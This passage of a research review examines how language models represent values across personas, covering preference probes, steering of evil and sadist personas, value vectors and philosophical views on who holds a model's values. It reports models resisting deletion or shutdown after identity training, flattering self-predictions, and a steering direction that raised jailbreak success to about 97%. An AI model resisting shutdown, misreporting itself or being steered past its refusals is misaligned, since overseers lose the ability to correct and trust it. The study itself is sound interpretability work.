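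The evil persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146. If the Assistant's probe tracked the Assistant's preferences regardless of which character the model was playing, its predictions should correlate with the evil persona's utilities at roughly the same value, but the actual correlation was +0.243.

That is also above the zero expected from separate representations, but the correlation is low and accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the second character's preferences better than the first character's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

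Beating this baseline doesn't require the score to reverse, though. Consider three tasks:

| Task | Assistant's utility | Evil persona's utility | Probe's score with the evil persona active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematical proof | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Phishing email | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The two sets of utilities correlate at −0.19. In the last column, the probe scores the phishing email as neither bad nor good, and its other scores are unchanged. Its scores now correlate with the evil persona's utilities at +0.33. Removing the email's bad score made the probe more accurate, even though the probe still doesn't reflect the evil persona's preference for the email. A similar effect may explain part of the real result, because the transfer test reads activations at the end of the user's message, where the harm gap in Gemma closed without reversing.

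The result for the evil persona also depends on the details of the experiment. The earlier report tested an Assistant probe on a sadist with the same name and much the same description, but used a neighbouring layer, a different token and another sample of tasks, and got −0.16. A probe trained on a villain predicted the sadist's preferences at 0.68, so the villain and the sadist had something in common that the Assistant probe did not pick up.

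A probe's accuracy on its own character is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own character and the least accurate on others, and the contrarian's was the reverse. This is probably because the slacker prefers whatever takes the least effort, which a probe can predict from a task's length and difficulty. Those features don't help with characters who don't mind work. The contrarian's tastes are harder to predict from visible features of the task, so its probe may have to rely more on the valuation itself.

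### Steering other characters

Steering gives much clearer results. The researchers pushed one task up and the other down along the Assistant's preference vector while Gemma played each of the six characters. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% to 95%, and the difference was at least 81 percentage points for every character. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect.

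The evil persona responded in the same direction as the other personas. It chose the benign task when the researchers pushed that task up and pushed a harmful one down. The character-relative hypothesis is the only one of the three that predicts this.

On open-ended prompts, the vector seems to strengthen whichever character is active. A judge model rated the evil persona's answers at 3.14 for evilness without steering and 4.9 with it, and the contrarian became more contrarian. The Assistant stayed at 1.02, almost the lowest possible rating, at every steering strength, so the vector doesn't add evilness by itself. Steering also affects how readily the model refuses requests, so part of the evil persona's higher rating may reflect less reluctance to play the role.

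Further experiments show roughly when the model chooses. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activation at the token that ends the user's message, and pasted it into a run with the order reversed. This changed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, and hardly ever from layer 35 on. So Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks in its middle layers, where steering works, then store a choice at the end of the message, which later layers read. The stored choice is partly a position, first or second, rather than a particular task. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the pasted activation still changed about 31% of choices, compared with 84% when the tasks stayed the same.

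The preference vector is only one contributor to this process, since deleting it left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged. Deleting a random direction changed more choices.

### What the characters don't share

The preference vector depends heavily on which character supplied the training data, so it doesn't simply track what the current character likes. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on each character except the Assistant and applied them to the others. The predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character the probe was trained on, but only 0.43 with those of the character the model was playing. For example, a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker tends to give scores closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's.

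The simplest explanation is that each probe mixes two kinds of information. One kind changes with the active character. The other kind describes the task, such as whether it involves a proof, and stays the same when the character changes. The probe picked it up because it happened to predict the training character's choices.

Training on several characters should then help, because features that work for only one of them become less useful. In the wallet example, adding the new villain's two activations to the training data would have ruled out two of the three probes, leaving only the one whose score followed the character. With 2,000 training tasks in every case, the average correlation with a character left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four. This improvement is hard to explain unless the characters share part of their representation.

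The probes' weights look much less alike. The average cosine similarity between the seven characters' probes was 0.09, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and the highest was 0.31. Taken at face value, this would support the view that the characters have separate concepts of value.

But the angle between two probes doesn't determine whether they give the same scores. Suppose the first two numbers of an activation always rise and fall together, so that the possible activations are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. A probe with w = (1, 0) reads the first number and a probe with w = (0, 1) reads the second. They are at right angles and always agree. In general, the correlation between two probes' scores is

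w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. Cosine similarity is the same formula with Σ left out, so the two can differ greatly when entries are strongly correlated, as they usually are in a language model. Gilg and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the transfer results over the angles.

Their argument shows that characters can share a representation even if their probes have low cosine similarity, but it doesn't explain why the similarity is so low here. When they retrained the Assistant's probe after removing one of the five sources of tasks, the new weights had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the old ones, so ridge regression evidently doesn't pick at random among the weights that would fit. But the retrained probes still had most of their training tasks in common with the original,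 which raises the similarity. Two Assistant probes trained on entirely different tasks would be a better baseline. If their similarity were also near 0.09, the low similarity between characters would not be evidence that their representations differ.

### A sadist in the weights

The characters so far came from prompts, but Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them written in a sadist's voice, until it chose the harmful task 78% of the time. The Assistant's probe scored 0.94 at predicting the Assistant's own preferences but −0.10 at predicting this sadist's. The sadist's probe scored 0.71 on the sadist's preferences and 0.05 on the Assistant's. We would expect this near-zero transfer in both directions if the model represented the two characters' preferences as separate concepts.

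The fine-tuning experiment used a different model as well as a different method, so it can't establish that prompting leaves the preference representation in place while fine-tuning builds a new one. The successful transfers between prompted characters were on Gemma, while the fine-tuned characters were on Qwen, which was already less responsive to prompting and steering. Qwen's harm gap never reversed under the evil prompt, and steering barely affected its choices, with a swing of 0.06 compared with Gemma's 0.94. The Qwen steering pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but stronger steering didn't increase the effect.

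Results from a third model suggest that fine-tuning isn't the whole explanation. Other researchers had trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to be sarcastic, poetic, loving and so on, including one malicious version. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama predicted the preferences of all eleven versions better than the ordinary model's utilities did. For the malicious version, the utilities correlated at −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25, almost the same as for the prompted evil persona on Gemma. The probe figures are somewhat generous because they use the best layer for each character.

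The remaining explanation is the size or design of the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to represent all its characters' preferences in a common space, while a larger one has room to keep them apart. Beckmann and Butlin, two of Gilg's co-authors, also reason from limited capacity in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), but they expect more sharing. They argue that a model of any fixed size can represent more if its characters reuse the same circuits and differ along only a few directions. They also distinguish shallow roles, such as Darwin, from deeper personas with stable values of their own, so a fine-tuned sadist might differ in kind from a prompted one. Testing both sadists on the same model with the same tasks would separate these explanations.

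### Is there one set of preferences underneath?

If one agent played all the characters, as in the shoggoth picture, its preferences might be detectable whichever character it was playing. The most obvious candidate for that agent is the Assistant, and probe predictions do correlate with the Assistant's preferences even when the probe is trained and tested on characters other than the Assistant. But many characters have preferences somewhat like the Assistant's, which could explain the correlation without a shared underlying agent.

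Gilg and colleagues therefore removed the part of each prediction that the utilities of the active and training characters could explain, then checked whose preferences the remainder resembled. The Assistant's preferences were the second-closest match, behind the mathematician's and about level with Aura's and the strategist's. Only the evil persona's preferences correlated negatively with the remainder. The Assistant didn't stand out, so the researchers report no clear common attractor.

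The test is good evidence against an Assistant hidden inside every character. It is weaker evidence against a shoggoth, because the researchers could compare the remainder only with the seven sets of preferences they had measured. A shoggoth's alien preferences might resemble none of these, and might also concern things that choices between tasks like writing a story and solving an equation would never reveal.

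### Preference or obedience?

The positive results might instead show that the vector tracks how well a task fits the instructions, rather than what the character prefers, because a persona prompt tells the model what to like. "You adore cheese" would then raise the score of a cheese task because choosing that task complies with the prompt.

The result of steering the evil persona towards benign tasks counts against this reading. If the vector increased compliance with the persona prompt, steering with it should have made the evil persona choose harm, whichever task the researchers steered towards. Instead, its choices shifted towards the steered task. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message, with a reply of "Understood." in between, made little difference: the chance of choosing the favoured task ranged from about 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% before. The fine-tuned Llama characters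 had no persona prompt to comply with.

Gilg and colleagues also used prompts that set two preferences against each other. For example, a model told that it loves mathematics and finds cheese tedious has to choose whether to do a mathematics problem about cheese. The model isn't told which preference matters more, yet changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. Their remaining arguments are that training used no persona prompt, which they admit proves little, and that steering also changes the Assistant's attitude.

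This evidence is enough to reject the explanation that the model simply obeys the persona prompt, but Gilg and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out in context. A vector that meant "this is the option to take" would pass the steering tests for every character, whether or not the model represented the option as good. The results with true and false statements count against this reading, because those statements involved no options. Still, experiments based on choices can't sharply distinguish representing a task as appealing to the current character from representing it as what that character would pick.

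### One axis for the good and the true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a similar kind of direction without using choices between tasks. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded the activation at the last token before its answer. The first principal component accounted for 26.3% of the variance in these activations, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

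They call this the *Valence-Assent Axis* because it lines up with both liking and agreeing. When the model judged whether words were positive or negative, positions on the axis correlated at 0.964 with positions on an axis derived from those words alone. When it judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the corresponding correlation was 0.995. Steering along the axis changed the model's verdicts on news headlines and its choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". Steering also changed the model's arguments. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the steered model asserted that "i" comes before "h". The researchers found the same kind of axis in eight models, all dense and instruction-tuned.

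The axis overlaps with the preference vector, since Gilg and colleagues' probe also separates true statements from false ones. But Lu, Song and Wang measured the model just before it gave a verdict. "Support", "positive" and "right" are all favourable verdicts, so the axis may represent the verdict more than the value behind it. In the smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth, which fits this reading. The researchers never changed the character. If the axis represents the speaker's verdict, theft should fall at the favourable end when the model plays a villain who approves of it. The researchers would then have found an axis that one speaker's verdicts share across topics.

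Directions that look favourable may not all represent the same thing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-8B play games in which it guessed a hidden rule, and built a direction by comparing its activations just before and just after it satisfied the rule. Pushing the model in this direction made it more confident and less likely to backtrack on mathematics problems. But raising an option's score in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. The direction seems to track whether the model's current attempt is going well, rather than whether an outcome is desirable.

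Even desirability can combine several kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that moral value influences some models' judgements of grammar and economic worth more than it influences people's. Removing the activation vectors associated with morality corrected this. So the models had a distinct representation of moral value that experimenters could isolate, although it also affected judgements that weren't about morality. A probe trained on overall preferences would mix that representation with everything else that makes a task attractive.

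### Weighing the three hypotheses

A fixed value concept is the least plausible of the three explanations for the preference vector in Gemma. The scores move when a single sentence about a character's interests changes, and pushing a task up along the vector makes even the evil persona prefer it. A character-relative concept explains both results. It can also explain why probes lean towards their training character and transfer so weakly to the evil persona, but only if the probes also pick up a good deal of descriptive information. In Qwen, the near-zero transfer to the sadist favours separate concepts, though it is hard to say how strongly without a prompted sadist for comparison.

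These positions are compatible if each character works out what it prefers in its own way and then writes the result onto a common direction that later layers use for choosing. Researchers would then find one representation when they steered that direction and several when they examined the earlier steps. Steering worked on Gemma, which shows that the characters' choices respond to the same signal, but it doesn't show that the characters compute that signal in the same way.

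Gemma may have further structure beyond the preference vector. After removing that vector, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on what remained, and then a third. The second followed the preferences of a wide range of characters almost as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third managed about 0.50 for characters with positive values but only 0.16 for characters who invert the usual ones. This third probe works mainly for characters who agree with the Assistant, which is roughly how a partly fixed representation would behave.

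The experiment was unlikely to find a concept that stays entirely fixed across characters, because its labels were the choices of whichever character was active. A representation of cruelty as bad would have predicted the evil persona's choices poorly when that persona chose cruelty, so training would have given it little weight. Finding a fixed concept requires labels that stay the same when the character changes.

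## Does a model separate the values it speaks from those it attributes to someone else?

Labels that stay the same for every character would not be enough on their own, because a text can express a value that its speaker doesn't hold. Take approval of keeping a lost wallet. A model can deal with it in at least four ways:

| What the model is doing | Example |
|---|---|
| Speaking as the Assistant | "You should return the wallet with the cash still in it." |
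| Speaking in a role | "Finders keepers. The cash is mine." |
| Reporting a character's view | "The villain thinks that whoever finds a wallet deserves the cash." |
| Classifying a text | "This speech defends keeping lost property." |

The Assistant could write the report or the classification while disapproving of theft. A probe can fail to distinguish what the speaker values from what the text is about if its training examples never required it to. Suppose the first number in an activation is high when the speaker approves of honesty, and the second is high whenever the text concerns honesty. The Assistant's advice to return the wallet raises both, so a probe trained on such advice can use either. The sentence "The villain despises honest people" raises only the second number, so a probe that relies on that number will give a high score even though nobody has approved of honesty.

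To find out what a probe reads, researchers need texts in which the speaker and the person described disagree.

### A character's beliefs and the facts of the story

Psychologists use stories about someone who is mistaken to test whether people understand others' beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories to study the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions and misses it in others. Each version comes with a statement about the pitcher, labeled for whether it is true and whether Noor believes it.

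| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Neither the type of milk nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her belief on its own, so a linear probe would struggle unless the model had already combined the two facts. Some heads distinguished all four rows of the table, so they tracked both Noor's belief and the truth.

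Steering showed that the model can use this information. Without steering, Mistral correctly answered 95% of questions about a character's belief when the belief was true, but only 33% when it was false. The researchers then steered the model along a direction for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true ones fell to 85%. Steering along a random direction, or along one for the character's belief alone, had no effect. Mistral is weak at this task compared with GPT-4, which answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly without steering.

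Zhu and colleagues treat the truth label as the model's own belief, although it only records what is true in the story. Values are harder to label because the facts of a story can settle what is in the pitcher but not whether returning a wallet is good. Researchers have to decide whose judgement to use for the label.

### Directions that serve more than one speaker

A model could track two people's states separately and still use the same direction for both at different moments. The directions that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from characters' emotions in stories may be an example, since those directions also changed Claude's own preferences.

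However, emotions are only indirect evidence about values. A thief may be delighted to find a wallet, and an honest person may be miserable about returning it. An emotion suggests that something matters to whoever feels it, so a researcher who finds a "sad" activation still has to work out who is sad and about what.

Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment in which the same representation seems to describe a different speaker on each turn. They used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to behave like Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experience. In one version, they kept the model near the Assistant's end of the Assistant Axis whenever it was writing. This changed its position on the axis during its own turns but made almost no difference during the user's turns. They conclude that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading the user's words,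 and its own character while writing.

The experiment covers one conversation in one model. If the result holds more widely, it may help explain why the evil persona's scores on the preference vector reversed at the end of its response but not at the end of the user's request.

### Values with and without an instruction

The most detailed comparison for values concerns the first two rows of the wallet table. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values that a model expresses by default with values that it expresses because a prompt tells it to. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: Achievement, Benevolence, Conformity, Hedonism, Power, Security, Self-Direction, Stimulation, Tradition and Universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They extracted the vectors as follows:

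1. Collect 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations that bear on these values.
2. Have the model answer them without a system prompt (the intrinsic condition) and with one that tells it to prioritise the target value (the prompted condition). The researchers drew on 500 such prompts, one of which begins "You value Stimulation".
3. Have GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response expresses the value. Its judgements agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time.
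4. Within each condition, take the difference in means between the responses that express the value and those that don't.

This gives an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector for every value. To find out what each contains that the other lacks, the researchers removed the overlap:

v_int⊥ = v_int − [(v_int·v_pr) / (v_pr·v_pr)] v_pr

Here v_int is the intrinsic vector, v_pr is the prompted vector, and v_int⊥ is the remainder of v_int after subtracting a fraction of v_pr. If v_int = (4, 3, 0) and v_pr = (5, 0, 0), that fraction is 20/25 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (5, 0, 0) from v_int leaves (0, 3, 0), which is at right angles to v_pr. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the prompted remainder, (1.8, −2.4, 0). Each remainder has length 3, compared with 5 for the original vectors.

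The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value overlapped in every model but were never identical. Removing the overlap reduced the prompted vectors' norm (length) by 32% to 73%, which corresponds to cosine similarities of about 0.73 to 0.96.

Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to individual neurons. Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. They kept the 15% of neurons whose directions had the largest component in the plane of the two value vectors. They then used singular value decomposition to find two axes in that plane: a common axis, for what the two vectors share, and a contrast axis, for how they differ. They counted a neuron as shared if it lay within 30 degrees of the common axis, and as unique if within 30 degrees of either end of the contrast axis. Shared neurons outnumbered both unique groups at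 every threshold they tried.

### What the shared and unique parts do

The researchers tested the vectors by steering the model with them while it answered a standard values questionnaire. The table gives the average change in score for Qwen2.5-7B across ten values and five languages. The vectors all came from English responses.

| Vector added | Multiple choice (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
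|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On multiple-choice questions, the prompted remainder kept almost three quarters of the full vector's effect, and the intrinsic remainder kept about a quarter. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted remainder's advantage in this model therefore depends on the question format, although in Llama-3.1-8B it appeared in both. Steering also affected behaviour in a benchmark built from text adventure games. The intrinsic Power vector raised power-seeking by 6.6% and the prompted one by 11.3%, while both Benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%.

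In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the activity of the neurons shared by the prompted and intrinsic vectors raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points. The increase was 0.86 for neurons unique to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those unique to the intrinsic one. The order was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, but all three interventions lowered the average score in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The shared part also reflects how the values relate to one another. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values such as Benevolence and Universalism close together and conflicting ones such as Benevolence and Achievement on opposite sides. The ten common axes roughly reproduce this circle, but the contrast axes don't. This is good evidence that the shared part represents the meaning of the values, though a model that could only classify texts by value might represent them in the same way.

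Steering with the intrinsic remainder produces more varied responses than steering with the prompted one. For Achievement, responses steered with the intrinsic remainder often contained general words such as "provide" and "consider", whereas those steered with the prompted remainder kept repeating "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". The neurons show a similar difference. Those unique to the intrinsic Achievement vector responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where the text didn't name the value. Neurons unique to the prompted vectors responded more to keywords like those in the prompts.

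The part of the prompted vectors that the intrinsic ones don't share seems to involve obedience. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They then added the mean difference to models given harmful requests and a system prompt urging them to comply. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same direction also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task that has little to do with Schwartz's values.

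How the researchers built the prompted vectors may explain this. In the prompted condition, the model was always instructed to prioritise the value, so the responses that expressed it were also the ones that obeyed the instruction. Subtracting the remaining responses therefore gives a vector that mixes the value with obedience. Any experiment that extracts a value direction from instructed characters could have the same problem.

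### Is an unprompted value an endorsed one?

Han and colleagues describe intrinsic values as inherent and learned in training, but their procedure requires only that the model express a value without being instructed to. Their example for Achievement shows how weak this requirement is. The response counted as expressing the value advises a user who wants a higher salary to negotiate and seek promotion, while the one counted as not expressing it answers a user who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. Both responses give the help the user asked for, so the contrast may reflect the users' goals more than the model's.

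The procedure also produces an intrinsic vector for each of the ten values, including pairs that conflict in Schwartz's theory, so a vector for one value doesn't show that the model favours it over the others. Questionnaire scores without steering are better evidence, because they differ between values. For example, the benevolence score was already so high that steering had little room to raise it.

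The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model reports someone else's values. The shared part might be just as active when a model neutrally summarises a traditionalist's opinions as when it recommends following tradition. The labels do not rule this out, because the judge classified only what each text expressed. Adding such a condition would be straightforward and would show how much of the shared part depends on who holds the value.

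### Can a model say what it values?

Asking the model would be simpler if its answers described the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine behavioural evaluations and models from six laboratories. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. When asked to predict its own rates, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject.

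Across all the evaluations, a model's predictions of its own behaviour from a description of the situation correlated with what it did at only 0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models could predict something about how AI systems behave, but had little or no special ability to predict their own behaviour. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted its behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). Frontier models did no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

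These low figures would be uninteresting if all the models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing distinctive to know about itself. The models did behave nearly alike on capability, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only 4% of the measurable variation was specific to the model. The figure was about 97% in some evaluations of how models follow policies while acting as agents.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than those the same model gave for AI agents in general. A model's statement about its values may therefore be closer than it looks to the third row of the wallet table, where the model reports on a familiar character, the AI assistant, in the first person. But the study measured predictions of behaviour, and someone can sincerely value honesty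 while misjudging how often they lie. The study therefore shows that self-report is a poor way to detect endorsement, but it doesn't rule out that models endorse some values.

### Training on first-person reactions

Training can change a model's self-description and its behaviour together. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of core beliefs, from cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on a few hundred immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all reflecting one of six core beliefs. They then tested the models on the other parts of the theory,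 which the training data didn't cover.

The test used a questionnaire of situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, so chance was 16.7%. On the parts of the questionnaire that training did not cover, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, they chose that belief about half the time, compared with the third expected by chance, so training did more than make their choices more negative or positive.

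The effect also extended to other tasks. On factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The belief persisted when the researchers gave the model another role.

Wu and colleagues then trained models on the same sentences presented as somebody else's thoughts, beginning "Sam thought". This shifted Llama-3.1-8B by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. Training on Sam's thoughts changed judgements about Sam slightly more than judgements about the model itself, while training on the model's own replies did the reverse. But judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, changed by a similar amount. The model therefore learned something about whose thoughts these were, but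 most of what it learned applied to everyone. Lampinen and colleagues found a larger gap for text in the model's context, where text explicitly framed as fiction changed the model's representations much less than role-play did.

"I am incapable" is a belief about oneself, not a view about what is worth pursuing, so these results apply to values only by analogy. They do suggest a better way to test whether a model endorses a value than asking it. If training a model to voice a value also changed its choices and explanations in situations the training never covered, the value would affect more than the statements the model was trained to make. A single direction might produce all those changes, and Wu and colleagues reproduced part of the shift by steering an untrained model.

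### Who would hold the values?

Endorsing a value requires an endorser, and philosophers disagree about who that would be in a language model. Their answers differ most clearly when the Assistant turns into a villain halfway through a conversation.

| View | What holds the values | If the Assistant becomes a villain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network, in all its conversations | One holder with inconsistent values |
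| Virtual instance | The model's processing of one conversation | One holder whose values change |
| Thread | The conversation, even if another model takes over | One holder whose values change |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Two holders, one after the other |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in all its conversations | Two holders, each of which may also be active elsewhere |

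In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defends the thread view. He argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to a conversation's memory. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model as the thing users talk to, partly because its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit any coherent set of beliefs and desires.

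Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a provider can switch models mid-conversation, and the new model receives only the text. A model stores intermediate results, called activations, for every token it processes and uses them to write the next one. When asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", Claude activated a representation of "rabbit" before writing the line's first word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would lack that plan and might end the line with "habit". On their account, values carried in stored activations would be replaced in the same way.

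The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further than either position. He thinks any lasting character is an illusion because too little connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations connect the steps. After leading Qwen into the Aura persona, they altered only the activations stored from its earlier turns. Its answer to "who are you?" changed from "ghost in the machine" to "language model" in all ten trials. Those activations had evidently been keeping the model in character.

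The same continuity is a problem for the instance-persona view. A villain who appears mid-conversation can access everything stored while the Assistant was speaking, so a supposedly new individual begins with someone else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people would say Gage remained the same person. The model-persona view has the opposite problem. Two users could tell two copies of Aura contradictory things, and a single mind would then believe both.

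One argument for the persona views is that people usually explain behaviour by appealing to a consistent set of values, which a persona has and a conversation that switches from Assistant to villain doesn't. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a related case for treating characters as having minds. Attributing beliefs and desires to a character makes a conversation easier to predict and explain, and on some theories of mind that is enough for the character to have them. But by that standard the villain in a novel would have desires too, since attributing greed to him helps a reader predict the next chapter. This argument alone therefore doesn't separate a character the model speaks as from one it only describes.

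The model's own opinion can't settle the dispute either, because training can change it. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify "I" with their weights, their current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training data contained only statements about identity, with no wishes or value judgements. Models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and those that identified with their running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. Their resistance to other changes mostly stayed the same or fell. How a model identifies itself may therefore affect what it tries to protect, whether or not that identification is correct.

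Evidence about representations bears more directly on the dispute. Beckmann and Butlin say that persona views gain support if a model's value-like states change with the persona, and lose support if they don't. They cite the preference vector as an example of change, although its scores only partly reversed for the evil persona. A representation that kept marking theft as bad while the model spoke as a thief would count against persona views.

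## Does a model playing a villain still represent what is good?

People can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, so we can't tell from a villain's behaviour whether he has unusual moral views or doesn't care that he is doing wrong. The same problem arises when a model writes a villain's lines. Philosophers have long argued about how far people can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and their distinctions help specify what an experiment on a model would have to show.

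### Judging an act good and being moved to do it

*Motivational internalism* is the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, so anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to return a wallet has at least some motivation to return it. Greed can outweigh that motivation, and many internalists allow that depression or irrationality can block it. *Motivational externalism* denies the necessary connection and holds that the motivation comes from something separate, such as a desire to do what is right. Most people have that desire, so judgement and motivation usually go together.

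The standard test case is the *amoralist*, who agrees that returning the wallet is right but is unmoved by this. Externalists think such a person is possible. Internalists often reply that the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgement. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that people sometimes use "good" as if in inverted commas, to mean what others call good, and an amoralist might use it only in that way.

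An amoralist is indifferent to the good, but some villains are drawn to an act *because* it is wrong. Milton's Satan says "Evil, be thou my good", which could mean that he will pursue what he knows to be evil or that he now counts evil as good.

Applying these distinctions to a model takes two measurements. The first tests judgement by checking whether an internal pattern separates good acts from bad ones, including acts outside the probe's training data. The second tests motivation by steering that pattern to see whether it affects the model's choices. For example, if a model plays a villain who keeps the wallet, the experimenter applies the Assistant's probe and then steers "keep" upwards.

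| Kind of villain | Score for return / keep | Effect of steering "keep" upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes what is good | +2 / −2 | Keeps the wallet less often |
| Amoralist | +2 / −2 | Calls keeping it right, but chooses as before |
| Counts evil as good | −2 / +2 | Keeps the wallet more often |
| Imitates villainous text | No consistent difference | No consistent effect |

A model that matched the amoralist row wouldn't refute internalism, because an internalist could say that the pattern represents only what people *call* good. That reply is especially hard to dismiss in the case of a language model, which learned the word "good" from other people's text.

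### Does a villain need a concept of good?

There is a simple argument that a model playing a villain still represents what is good. To betray a friend, a villain has to know what friends expect of each other, and to pass as honest, he has to know how honest people behave. So a model that couldn't represent loyalty or honesty would miss most of the opportunities for treachery that a skilled villain takes.

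Cleo Nardo made a related argument in a 2023 essay, *The Waluigi Effect*, named after Nintendo's Luigi and his malicious counterpart. Nardo claimed that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out a character with the opposite property. One reason is the amount of information needed to specify a character. A polite, honest and careful assistant takes a long description, but once that description exists, "the opposite of that" adds only a few words. In the notation of information theory,

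K(villain | hero) ≪ K(villain)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) is the length when y is already available. Nardo also pointed out that fiction is full of apparent heroes who turn out to be villains, and that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them.

A network that stored villains this compactly would reuse its representation of the hero's values and change only how the character responds to them, which would match the first row of the table. But the argument is about the shortest possible description, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will find it. Villains are common enough in fiction for a model to learn them directly, and the early appearance of OLMo's evil vector suggests that crude villainy is easy to learn. A model could learn that villains sneer and threaten without first learning what a good person would do.

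"Opposite" is also ambiguous. The opposite of returning a wallet could be keeping the cash, burning it, or planting the wallet on an innocent man. A writer who knows only that returning it is good can't tell which of these suits the character.

The argument shows that a convincing villain needs to know what *other people* regard as good. He can know this as a fact about his victims, much as a con artist knows what a buyer likes. It doesn't follow that the model represents the villain's crimes as bad while it speaks for him, and the partial reversal of the evil persona's preference scores suggests that it may not.

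### Recognising harm and helping anyway

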